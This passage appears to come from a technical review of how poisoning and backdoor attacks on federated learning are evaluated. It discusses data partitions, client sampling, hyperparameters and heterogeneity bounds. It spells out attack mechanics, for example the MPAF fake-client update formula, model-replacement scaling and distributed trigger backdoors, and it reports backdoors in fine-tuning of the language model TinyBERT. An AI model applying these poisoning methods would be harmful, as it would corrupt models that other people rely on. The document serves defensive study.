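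Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients selected per round made no noticeable difference, except under model poisoning of the plain mean, where a larger sample is more likely to include the one malicious client the attack needs. This seems to conflict with the theory above, but they tested sample size with 1% malicious clients, for which the formula from Allouah and colleagues requires only ten clients per round. With 20% malicious clients, a sample of 25 would have been too small. Shejwalkar and colleagues also listed guarantees for randomly selected clients as an open problem, which the later theory partly solves.

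### Later tests of the same question

Khan and colleagues made the same argument at a larger scale. They trained a language model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, treating each of about 300,000 users as a client and selecting 50 per round for 1,500 rounds. The server combined updates with the plain mean and faced the Fang attack, which pushes the model in the opposite direction from honest updates. The attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious, but an attacker would have to control about 60,000 devices to reach that share. It had no effect at small shares, which the paper gives as under 5% in one sentence and under 2% in another, so 2% is the safer figure to cite.

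This result supports the point about scale, but it doesn't show that the plain mean is safe. With 2% malicious clients and 50 clients selected per round, at least one malicious client takes part in about 64% of rounds. An attacker could ruin an ordinary average in any one of those rounds by sending an arbitrarily large update. The model probably survived because this attack keeps its updates to a moderate size, or because the server applied the average through Adam, an optimizer that limits the size of each step. Khan and colleagues note the contrast with *Back to the Drawing Board*, where even 0.01% malicious clients had some effect. The two papers share two authors, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, so their agreement is not fully independent.

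Chen and colleagues also reject fixed participation and large malicious shares. But their "practical" setting has 1% to 10% malicious clients in a federation of 100, which is at least 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. They tested backdoors, which *Back to the Drawing Board* did not. Several attacks that succeeded almost everywhere under ideal conditions became unreliable under practical ones, especially on tables of shopping and hospital records, but several still succeeded often on image and text data. The conclusion that simple defenses are enough therefore can't be extended to backdoors without separate tests. Comparing the ideal and practical conditions also doesn't isolate the effect of random selection, because the practical setting also has more varied data, slower devices and less reliable connections.

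### Fake clients

The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% apply to real devices that an attacker has taken over. An attacker might instead register fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep such clients out, and argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its account checks before deploying federated learning.

Mozaffari and colleagues divide the literature into papers on compromised clients, which assume that the attacker controls less than 1% of clients, and papers on fake clients, which assume more than 10%. Fake clients are cheaper because one computer can run many emulated phones. The attacker also controls each emulator completely and has no security software to evade. Adding 250 fake clients to a federation of 1,000 real ones makes 20% of its clients malicious.

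A fake client has no real data, but some attacks don't need any. In MPAF, which Cao and Gong published in 2022, the attacker picks a model $\theta'$ with random parameters, whose accuracy is no better than guessing. In each round, every fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(\theta' - \theta^t)$$

where $\theta^t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. This pulls the global model toward the useless one. If 10% of the selected clients are fake and $\lambda = 10$, their contribution to a plain mean is exactly $\theta' - \theta^t$. The server then replaces its trained model with the random one, plus 90% of that round's average honest update. The attacker needs to know only the global model, which the server sends to every selected client. Norm clipping weakens the attack by shortening the scaled updates. And because all fake clients push toward the same $\theta'$, they are also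 the kind of attacker that FoolsGold looks for.

The risk from fake clients depends on how a federation admits participants. Mozaffari and colleagues consider them plausible where the training software is insecure or where clients are social-media accounts, and implausible for Gboard or Apple's Siri, which check devices. They also describe a hybrid attacker, who compromises a few real clients, perhaps internet-connected cameras or routers, and trains an image generator on their data. The attacker then uses the synthetic images to compute more damaging updates for a larger number of fake clients. In their experiments on FEMNIST and CIFAR10, hybrid attacks offered a range of trade-offs between the low cost of fake clients and the greater impact of compromised ones.

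A 20% malicious fraction can be realistic for a federation with open registration but far too high for one that verifies devices. A defense paper that uses this figure should state which kind of federation it assumes. It should also give fake clients only what they would really have, because an attack that computes its updates from genuine client data assumes that the attacker has compromised a real client.

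### One large push or many small ones

Two attackers with the same number of clients can also differ in when they act. In a single-shot attack, malicious clients send poisoned updates in only one round, usually scaled up to outweigh the honest ones. In a multi-shot attack, they send poisoned updates whenever the server selects them over a longer period. Some papers use a third schedule, in which a malicious client takes part at fixed intervals, such as every tenth round.

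*BackFed* tested the same defenses under single-shot and multi-shot schedules. On CIFAR-10 it used 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and selected 10 per round. The multi-shot attack ran for 300 rounds with random selection, starting from a model that had already converged. The attackers taught the model to respond to a fixed patch of pixels. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack window. ASR is the share of images with the patch that the model labels as the attacker wants.

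| Aggregation rule | ASR, multi-shot | ASR, single-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% |

A paper that tested only the single-shot attack would recommend the trimmed mean and reject Krum. It would reach the opposite conclusion if it tested only the multi-shot attack, under which the trimmed mean did worse than no defense.

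The size of the updates explains much of this. The single-shot attackers scaled up their updates, and the trimmed mean removes the extreme values this produces, while norm clipping shrinks the updates. The multi-shot attackers poisoned only 20 of every 64 training examples and did not scale their updates, which therefore looked much like those of honest clients. Because the two attacks differ in both timing and scaling, the experiment doesn't show how much timing alone matters. Chen and colleagues argue that a careful attacker would never scale updates, because scaling visibly harms accuracy on ordinary inputs.

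*BackFed* attributes Krum's failure to the scaled updates lying far from the honest ones but close to each other, so that Krum treats them as the consensus. With ten updates, Krum can allow for at most three malicious ones and compares each update with its five nearest neighbors, so a scaled update gets a low score only if at least five others like it are present. But six malicious updates out of ten should also defeat the trimmed mean, whose ASR was 0.8%. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the software's Krum used fewer neighbors or the rounds differed in composition. Krum's failure also did not recur on FEMNIST, where its ASR was 0.2% under the multi-shot attack and 0.6% under the single-shot one. The trimmed mean's results on FEMNIST were similar to its earlier ones, at 85.6% under the multi-shot attack and 0.5% under the single-shot one.

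The selection schedule can also change the ranking of attacks. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, the attacker splits the trigger into fragments and gives each malicious client a different one to train on. At test time, the attacker shows the model the complete trigger. Xie and colleagues reported that this worked better than giving every malicious client the whole trigger, but they assumed that the server selects the malicious clients together, at regular intervals.

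*BackFed* found the reverse under random selection. With the plain mean on CIFAR-10, DBA reached an ASR of 37.8%, against 58.2% for a whole trigger with the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. When the server selects 10 of 100 clients and 10 are malicious, two or more malicious clients are selected together in only 26% of rounds. So in most rounds the model learns at most one fragment of the trigger, and later honest updates can weaken it before the other fragments arrive. When *BackFed* restored conditions like those in the original DBA paper, DBA became stronger and its effect lasted longer.

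## Datasets and how they are split among clients

Robust aggregation rules look for updates that differ from the rest, so an attacker can do more damage when the honest clients differ more from one another. In the earlier example with one parameter, nine honest clients sent values between 0.8 and 1.2, and an attacker who also sent 0.8 moved the trimmed mean from 1.0 to 0.975. If the honest values are spread ten times as far around the same average, at −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, an attacker who sends −1, as one honest client does, moves the trimmed mean to 0.75. The error is ten times as large, and nothing in that round's updates shows which −1 is malicious.

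Some aggregation rules fail when clients' data differ, even without an attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which every client holds either −1 or +1. With six clients at −1 and five at +1, the average is −0.09, but the median is −1 and Krum also picks −1. If ten honest clients are split evenly, a single attacker can set the median to either value by submitting that value.

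### Easy and hard datasets

Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on four image datasets, with 20% of clients malicious and running the Fang attack. Under FedAvg, accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST and by 50 points on CIFAR10, the largest loss. (Elsewhere they report that MNIST accuracy fell from 98% to 96%.) A run with the plain mean under the same attack would show how much of the MNIST result is due to the defense.

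FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, came closer to the original accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on FEMNIST and CIFAR10. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, compared with 92% originally. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it raised accuracy from 64% to 72.7%, compared with 75.2% originally. The repaired models stayed 11 points below the original on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR10.

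These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the dataset. Khan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet20 on CIFAR10, with different batch sizes and numbers of rounds. Their description of MNIST as "intrinsically robust" is also too strong. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), which introduced the Fang attack, reports that the attack raised the trimmed mean's error on MNIST from 6% to 23% when clients took one gradient step per round for 2,000 rounds. On CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images with only 40 training images per client, the error rose from 17% to 69%.

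### The Dirichlet and Fang partitions

MNIST and CIFAR10 do not come divided among clients, so the experimenter has to divide them. Both common ways of doing this give clients unequal mixes of classes.

The Dirichlet partition has a parameter α, which is unrelated to the malicious fraction that some papers write with the same letter. The version that fits the histograms in Khan and colleagues works like this for 100 clients:

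1. Take one class and draw 100 random shares that add up to 1, one per client, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α.
2. Deal out the images of that class in those proportions.
3. Repeat with fresh shares for each of the other classes.

With a small α, a few clients receive most of each class and many receive none. The clients' datasets also differ in size. At α = 0.1 with ten equally sized classes, the standard deviation of the dataset sizes is about 95% of the average. In another version, the experimenter draws a class mix for each client, which can keep the datasets the same size.

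The Fang partition, from the same paper as the Fang attack, has a parameter $p$ called the degree of non-IID:

1. Divide the clients into as many equal groups as there are classes.
2. Send each image of class $l$ to group $l$ with probability $p$, and otherwise to one of the other groups at random.
3. Give it to a random client within that group.

With ten classes, $p = 0.1$ gives IID data. The paper's default is $p = 0.5$, with 100 clients of which 20 are malicious. A client with 500 images then has about 250 from its group's main class and 28 from each other class. So do the other nine clients in its group, because step 3 makes their datasets random samples from the same mix. When Khan and colleagues plotted the clients' class counts on a two-dimensional map, the Fang clients formed tight clusters for every $p$ above 0.2. Nearly all of these clients had every class and about the same number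 of images, which is unusual in real federations. (Khan and colleagues print the share for each of the other groups as $p/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. It should be $(1-p)/(C-1)$, since the shares must add up to 1.)

Near-identical honest clients also distort tests of particular defenses. FoolsGold treats similar updates as a sign of fake clients, so the ten honest clients in each group of the Fang partition look suspicious. The way clients are numbered can distort results too. If the software fills the groups in order and makes the first 20 clients malicious, the attacker controls two whole groups. At $p = 0.9$, the honest clients would then hold only about 9% of the images of those two classes, and accuracy would fall even if the defense removed every malicious update.

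Papers use "non-IID" to describe Dirichlet partitions with α values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. One way to compare these partitions is by the chance that two random images from the same client belong to the same class, which averages about $(\alpha+1)/(C\alpha+1)$ for $C$ classes.

| Split of ten equal classes | Chance that two images from one client share a class |
|---|---|
| IID | 10% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.9 | 19% |
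| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 25% |
| Fang, $p$ = 0.5 | 28% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.2 | 40% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 55% |
| Fang, $p$ = 0.9 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues use α = 0.9 for the setting they call practical, but at that value the clients' data is not far from IID.

Khan and colleagues compared the two partitions on Fashion-MNIST, using the trimmed mean with and without the Fang attack:

| Split | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, Fang attack | Loss |
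|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, $p$ = 0.1 | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| Fang, $p$ = 0.9 | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 points |

They attribute the gap to the Dirichlet partition being more heterogeneous. But by the measure in the previous table, the Fang partition at $p = 0.9$ is more heterogeneous, and it also gives lower accuracy without an attack. The average skew of a client's data therefore can't explain why the loss is three times as large under the Dirichlet partition. The grouping of the Fang clients may explain it, since each honest client has nine others with nearly the same data distribution. Dataset size may also matter, because the trimmed mean gives a client with 20 images the same weight as one with 2,000. The experiment changed grouping and dataset size together, but a Dirichlet partition with equal dataset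 sizes would separate their effects.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, use a third method to split the data. They distribute a fraction $1-\rho$ of the images at random, then sort the rest by label and distribute those in order. In their MNIST tests, six of the 20 clients were malicious, and each of the six sent an update seven times as long as the honest average. The trimmed mean reached 75% accuracy at both $\rho = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.6$, but only 15% at $\rho = 0.7$. Across the same three settings, the median's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% to 9%. Its standard deviation across runs was 34 points at $\rho = 0.6$, so some runs had probably failed already. Between $\rho = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.7$, the main class grows only from about 64% to 73% of a client's data. A test at one level of heterogeneity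 can easily miss a drop this steep, so it is better to report a curve of accuracy across several levels.

### Data with real owners

Some datasets are already divided by person. According to Khan and colleagues, FEMNIST has 671,585 images in 62 classes from 3,400 writers, or about 200 images per writer. Stack Overflow has about 136 million examples, divided by user. Researchers can also divide Reddit comments by author.

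Natural divisions contain kinds of variation that artificial ones leave out. According to Chen and colleagues, clients' data can differ in labels, features, quality and quantity. The Dirichlet partition varies the mix of labels and sometimes the quantity. It draws every client's sevens from the same pool, whereas FEMNIST's clients are individual writers, who may form the digit differently. In Khan and colleagues' tests, FLDetector caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST.

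Khan and colleagues recommend the Dirichlet partition over the Fang partition because its histograms of dataset sizes and classes per client look more like those of real federated datasets. This is a reasonable argument that Dirichlet data looks more realistic, but it doesn't show that a defense's score on Dirichlet data predicts its score on natural data. Showing that would require running the same defenses on both.

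Experiments on the same natural dataset can also use different federations. Khan and colleagues sampled 300 FEMNIST writers and had all of them take part in every round. *Back to the Drawing Board* simulated 34,000 FEMNIST clients, ten times the number of writers, so its clients can't each have been a different writer. The heterogeneity of a natural dataset is also fixed, so experimenters still need an artificial split to measure how results change as heterogeneity increases.

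### Slow devices and lost connections

TFLlib, a simulator built by Chen and colleagues, also models differences in clients' hardware and network quality. For each client, it draws two numbers from Gaussian distributions centered on zero and truncated to the range 0 to 1. A higher first number means a slower device, which makes fewer passes over its data before reporting. The client's update is more likely to never reach the server if the second number is higher. In the practical setting, the spread parameter of both distributions is 0.1. The notation does not specify whether this is a variance or a standard deviation, so the average draw is about 0.25 or 0.08, respectively. In the ideal setting, the spread is zero, so all clients are equally fast and reliable.

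Differences in how much clients train and whether their updates reach the server could affect a defense in at least two ways. An honest client that makes one pass over its data usually sends a shorter update than one that makes five, so honest updates vary more and malicious ones are harder to detect. Lost updates also change the share of received updates that are malicious. If the server selects ten clients, two of them malicious, and three honest ones drop out, that share rises from 20% to 29%. Krum needs at least seven updates to tolerate two malicious clients, so a fourth dropout would leave it with too few.

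Chen and colleagues didn't measure these effects on defenses, since their main experiments use the plain mean. They also never varied device speed or connection quality alone. They argue that slow hardware can hurt the attacker too, because an attack that needs extra computation, or has to wait for honest clients' updates, may miss the server's deadline.

### The limit on any defense

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that heterogeneity lowers the share of malicious clients that any method can tolerate. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of honest clients, $L_i$ the loss of client $i$ and $L_\mathcal{H}$ their average loss. The honest clients satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, for every setting $\theta$ of the model's parameters,

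$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_\mathcal{H}(\theta)\rVert^2 \le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla L_\mathcal{H}(\theta)\rVert^2$$

The left side is the variance of the honest clients' gradients. $G^2$ bounds the variance that remains at the best model for the honest clients as a group, where their average gradient is zero. $B^2$ limits how fast the variance can grow as the model moves away from that point.

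Earlier analyses bounded the variance of client gradients only by a constant $G^2$, which fails even for simple regression. If one client's gradient is $\theta$ and another's is always 0, their average is $\theta/2$ and their variance is $\theta^2/4$, which no constant can bound for all $\theta$. But this variance equals the squared average gradient, so a bound of $B^2$ times the squared average gradient holds with $B^2 = 1$.

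With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

This threshold is called the breakdown point. For $B^2 = 1$ it is one third, not the one half that applies when $B = 0$. Below the threshold, for strongly convex losses with curvature at least $\mu$, the worst-case error is still at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

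With the 20% malicious clients that many papers use, the middle factor grows quickly:

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Middle factor at 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 20% | no finite bound |

The proof uses two situations that look identical to the server. One group of $f$ clients pulls the model toward a distant point, a second group of $f$ clients pulls equally hard toward zero, and the remaining clients pull weakly toward zero. Either group of $f$ could be the malicious one, and the best model for the honest clients differs between the two cases, so any model the server chooses is wrong in at least one of them. When $B$ is large, the weak pull can be so weak, and the distant point so far away, that the error is unbounded.

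Allouah and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on MNIST with one class per client, ten honest clients and one to nine malicious ones that reversed their gradients. The trimmed mean, median, Krum and geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) each failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. The closest shares tested on either side of a quarter were 3 in 13 and 4 in 14, so if the theoretical limit caused the failure, $B^2$ would be between about 1.5 and 2.3.

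Particular rules may fail well before the limit. The guarantee that Allouah and colleagues prove for robust gradient descent requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly a rule's error responds to disagreement among honest clients. At 20% malicious clients, the best possible $\kappa$ is 1/3, which allows any $B^2$ below 3. The formula that Wang and colleagues list for the trimmed mean gives a $\kappa$ of about 2.7, so its guarantee covers only $B^2$ below about 0.375, though the rule may still work above that.

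The limit can also be too pessimistic. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives the disagreement from a statistical model instead of assuming a bound on it. In linear regression with fresh data every round, the counterpart of $B^2$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples each client uses. With enough samples, the condition on $\kappa B^2$ no longer matters, but the error from real differences between clients remains. The two results don't conflict, because the paper assumes that every honest client's inputs have the same covariance. This assumption rules out the regression example above, in which the clients' inputs differ.

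Large models may also avoid this problem. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a network with enough parameters can fit every honest client's data at once. All honest gradients are then zero at the best model, so $G$ is zero, and training can reach that model if $B^2$ and the share of malicious clients are small enough.

In a simulation, the experimenter knows which clients are honest and can roughly estimate $G^2$ and $B^2$ by recording the variance of the honest gradients and the squared length of their average throughout training. A test with 40% malicious clients is within the limit only if $B^2$ is below 0.5. If every defense collapses at about the same malicious share, the data split may be the cause, and ranking defenses beyond that share means little. The bound describes the worst-case problem for a given $G$ and $B$, so it can't predict accuracy on a particular dataset. It also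 covers only single gradients, not the updates clients send after several local passes under FedAvg.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which makes the inputs to an aggregation rule more alike. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$ updates, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. This divides the variance among honest inputs by $s$.

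"Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing" tests a defense that averages client updates in small random groups, or buckets, before aggregating them. It uses MNIST sorted by label and then divided among clients, so each client holds only a few of the digits. The first test had no attackers but made some classes much rarer than others. In the second, 5 of 25 clients ran the mimic attack, in which all malicious clients copy one honest client and so give its data extra weight. Both tests compared accuracy with and without buckets of two.

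| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

Bucketing helped all three robust rules, but the plain mean beat them in every column. On IID data, the same rules kept accuracy above 97% without attackers and above 90% under the mimic attack. The first column also shows why a test needs to run the defense without attackers on the same split. Without that run, a reader would blame the attacker for a loss of accuracy that the median causes by itself.

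With bucketing, one malicious update spoils its whole bucket, so the malicious share can grow by a factor of $s$. If 20 clients are shuffled randomly into buckets of two, five attackers land in five different buckets 52% of the time and spoil half of the ten buckets. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found on MNIST at $\rho = 0.5$ that rules with bucketing failed when more than four of the 20 clients were malicious, while the same rules without it tolerated at least six.

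*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing can't guarantee less heterogeneity in every round, because the shuffle may put similar clients in the same bucket. Its alternative, nearest-neighbor mixing, replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. In Wang and colleagues' tests, aggregation rules that used this step stayed accurate at $\rho = 0.5$ when nine of the 20 clients were malicious. With six malicious clients, they failed once $\rho$ exceeded 0.8, probably because an honest client's nearest neighbors then included malicious ones.

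### Text and language models

Methods of splitting image data don't carry over directly to text. The same α produces a different degree of skew when a dataset has fewer classes. At α = 0.9, two examples from one client share a class about 68% of the time on IMDB, a set of movie reviews labeled positive or negative, compared with 50% for IID data. On AGNews, which has four news topics, the figures are 41% and 25%. Next-word prediction has many more classes. The model that Khan and colleagues trained on Stack Overflow has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so splitting the data by user makes more sense than splitting it by label.

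For their text experiments under practical conditions, Chen and colleagues used federated learning to fine-tune TinyBERT, a small pre-trained language model, on IMDB and AGNews for 500 rounds while malicious clients ran four backdoor attacks. The stronger attacks kept a high success rate over the last tenth of training and reduced ordinary accuracy fairly little. Backdoors therefore threaten the fine-tuning of at least one small language model, as well as image models.

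These experiments don't show whether the defenses also work on language models, because the server used the plain mean. The same is true of Khan and colleagues' Stack Overflow test, which used an older recurrent network. TinyBERT only sorted texts into two or four classes, so its results are weak evidence about large models that generate text. The theoretical limits don't assume the data are images, so they should apply to language models too, but using them requires estimates of $G$ and $B$ for the specific model and users. Fine-tuning a large model might make $G$ small, for the reason Karimireddy and colleagues give, unless users want different answers to the same prompt. In that case no single model can fit them all, and an attacker's examples may look like just another user's preference.

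## Training settings and the defense's own parameters

The FedRecover paper reports that the Fang attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% when clients trained with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds. Khan and colleagues tuned a FedAvg run that reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered it only to 96%. In both experiments, 20% of clients were malicious. A reader who saw only the losses of 15 points and two points might credit the second experiment with a better defense.

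Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to how long the attacker has. A robust rule such as the trimmed mean lets a small harmful shift through in each round. With 20 malicious clients in every round, the server receives 40,000 malicious updates over 2,000 rounds but 1,000 over 50.

The number of rounds can't be the whole explanation. A FedAvg update adds up many gradient steps, so it is longer than a single gradient and an attacker can hide a larger shift in it. On CIFAR10, the trimmed mean lost 50 points in a FedAvg run of only 100 rounds. Khan and colleagues also tuned FedAvg for accuracy but copied their FedSGD settings from earlier defense papers, so their comparison partly reflects the difference in tuning. Continuing the attacked FedAvg run to 2,000 rounds would show how much of the protection comes from stopping early. This matters for services that have no final round because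 they keep updating their models.

Faster training also doesn't improve the defense. The trimmed mean is the same rule under both algorithms, and if the plain mean would also have lost only two points in the FedAvg run, the trimmed mean didn't help there.

### How honest clients train

The honest clients' settings affect backdoors too. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) compared the settings in 15 papers on backdoor attacks. In those papers, honest clients nearly always make two passes over their data per round, while malicious clients make between one and 15.

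In A3FL, an attack that keeps adapting its trigger to the current global model, the honest clients' learning rate drops to 0.002 when the attack starts. When Lachnit and Karame held the rate constant at 0.02 and changed nothing else, the backdoor's average success after the attack fell by about 42%, and the time it stayed above 50% fell by up to 79%. Clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

A simplified version of their model explains why. Let $q$ be the malicious share of clients, $\eta_b$ and $\eta_m$ the learning rates of honest and malicious clients, and $F_b$ and $F_m$ their losses. If each client takes one gradient step and the server uses the plain mean, then

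$$w_{t+1} = w_t - (1-q)\,\eta_b \nabla F_b(w_t) - q\,\eta_m \nabla F_m(w_t)$$

If the malicious and honest gradients have the same length and point in opposite directions, the malicious updates outweigh the honest ones when $q\,\eta_m > (1-q)\,\eta_b$, where $q$ is the fraction of malicious clients and $\eta_m$ and $\eta_b$ are the malicious and honest learning rates. With 10% malicious clients, the attacker needs a learning rate more than nine times the honest one. A3FL's malicious clients also use a learning rate of 0.002, so raising only the honest rate to 0.02 made the honest steps ten times as long as the attacker's. An attacker who noticed this could raise its own rate.

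Lachnit and Karame therefore also varied the attacker's settings and recorded the highest ASR it could reach. They used CIFAR-10 with the plain mean and 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and selected 10 clients per round. Besides A3FL, they tested three other attacks:

- Chameleon makes poisoned examples resemble the target class inside the model.
- DarkFed trains on synthetic data.
- FCBA trains on combinations of trigger fragments.

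| Change in the honest clients' training | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | −4 points | −52 | −41 | −32 |
| Passes per round from 2 to 20 | −13 | −62 | −35 | −27 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | −4 | −24 | −67 | not comparable |

The last entry is missing because FCBA's scaled updates destroyed the model at some batch sizes, which drove both ASR and clean accuracy down.

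Lachnit and Karame searched 24 combinations of training settings and recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that decays slowly, ten passes per round and batches of 32. With these settings and no defense, the ASR of the Chameleon attack fell from 72% to 12%, even though the attacker also tuned its own settings. Clean accuracy fell by about four points. The A3FL attack remained strong while it was running, but its backdoor faded almost as soon as the attack stopped. On average, tuned training without a defense did as well as tuned training with Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan or FoolsGold. A new defense should therefore have to outperform plain averaging with well-tuned training settings.

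The recommended settings require more computation than the paper suggests. Training reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247, which Lachnit and Karame present as roughly offsetting the extra work per round. But with ten local passes per round, 164 rounds require 1,640 passes over each participating client's data, more than three times the 494 required by 247 rounds of two passes. The experiments also cover only image classification, with a Dirichlet partition at α = 0.9. With more unequal data, ten local passes could make honest clients' updates differ more and a robust rule less effective.

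### The server's learning rate and weights

In the original FedAvg, the server's learning rate $\eta_s$ is 1. When the server multiplies the average by another rate or passes it to an optimizer such as Adam, the algorithm belongs to a family called FedOpt. Zhang and colleagues list FedOpt as the basis of five backdoor attacks. Papers don't always distinguish the two. *BackFed*, for example, calls its baseline FedAvg but gives the server an adjustable learning rate.

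The server learning rate $\eta_s$ affects model replacement, an attack in which a malicious client tries to replace the global model with its own. If the server averages $n$ updates equally and the honest ones are close to zero, the attacker must multiply its update by $n/\eta_s$. With ten clients per round, this factor is 10 when $\eta_s = 1$ and 100 when $\eta_s = 0.1$. An attacker who assumes $\eta_s = 1$ when the server uses $\eta_s = 0.1$ moves the global model only a tenth of the way to the malicious one. A low server learning rate can therefore make a defense look effective when the attack was scaled for a different rate.

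The first version of *BackFed*, from July 2025, reports that with a higher server rate $\eta_s$, a backdoor takes hold faster but is also forgotten faster once the attack stops. Suppose each honest round removes a fraction $\eta_s$ of the remaining backdoor, so that one round at $\eta_s = 1$ would erase it. Ten honest rounds would then leave 35% of the backdoor at $\eta_s = 0.1$, but only 0.1% at $\eta_s = 0.5$. A real model won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the example shows why a ranking by ASR during the attack can differ from a ranking by how long the backdoor lasts.

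That version recommends a server rate of 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise. Its own defense tests use 0.1 for every defense that has a server rate, so the comparison is uniform, but the rate is below the recommended range.

Papers also differ in whether the server weights clients by dataset size or equally. Under size weighting, if nine honest clients hold 500 examples each and one malicious client claims to hold 4,500, the malicious client gets 50% of the weight, compared with 10% under equal weighting. When dataset sizes are unequal, the attacker's influence depends on which clients it controls, even if it reports their sizes truthfully. The median and Krum normally ignore dataset size, so comparing them with a size-weighted mean changes both the aggregation rule and the weights.

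### Starting from scratch or from a trained model

Of the 15 attacks that Lachnit and Karame list, six run in every round and nine only within a window of one to 330 rounds. Many of these windows start when the model has nearly converged. Honest updates are usually shorter by then, so an attacker's update of a given length has more influence on the global model. Papers also differ in when they consider a model converged. On CIFAR-10, the attack starts at a clean accuracy of 74% in *BackFed* and 86% in Lachnit and Karame.

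Starting from a trained model can hide how much a defense reduces accuracy. *BackFed* loads a model trained with the plain mean, runs the defense without an attack, and then introduces the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the first stage lasts 2,000 rounds and the second 300. To measure the loss of accuracy separately, *BackFed* also trained models from scratch with each defense and no attacker. On FEMNIST, accuracy reached 74.8% with the plain mean, 54.1% with the median and only 10.2% with FoolsGold.

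A test that trains the model from scratch includes this effect and also exposes the defense to the early rounds, when updates are large and change quickly. A test that starts from a trained model suits a service that adds a defense to an existing system. Results from one kind of test don't carry over to the other.

### How many attackers the defense expects

Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of the number of malicious clients. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that underestimating this number can make both the aggregated update and the trained model arbitrarily bad, even for losses on which gradient descent normally reaches the best solution.

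Overestimating the number of attackers can also discard honest updates. Suppose eight honest clients send 0, two honest clients with unusual data send 5, and there is no attacker. The mean is 1.0. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives 0.625, and one that drops two at each end gives 0, which removes the unusual clients' contribution.

Khan and colleagues avoid both errors by setting the trimmed mean to drop as many values at each end as there are malicious clients. *BackFed* gives Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious clients in each round, which also affects the defense's detection scores. Multi-Krum flags exactly that many updates, so each honest update it flags means it missed a malicious one, and its precision and recall are always equal. In rounds without an attacker, its false-alarm rate is 0% because it was given a count of zero and flagged nothing. FLAME, which was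 not given the count, wrongly flagged 39% of updates in such rounds.

On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught between 0.2% and 37% of malicious updates, depending on the attack, even when it was given the exact number of malicious clients. DeepSight caught 94% for three of the five attacks without being given that number, though about 40% of the updates it flagged were honest. A fair comparison would give every defense the same information, or run Multi-Krum with estimates of the number that are too low and too high.

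### Clipping thresholds

In the earlier example, where nine honest clients sent values that averaged 1.0 and a malicious client sent −100, the result of norm clipping depends on the threshold $M$ as follows:

| Threshold $M$ | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 10 | −0.10 |

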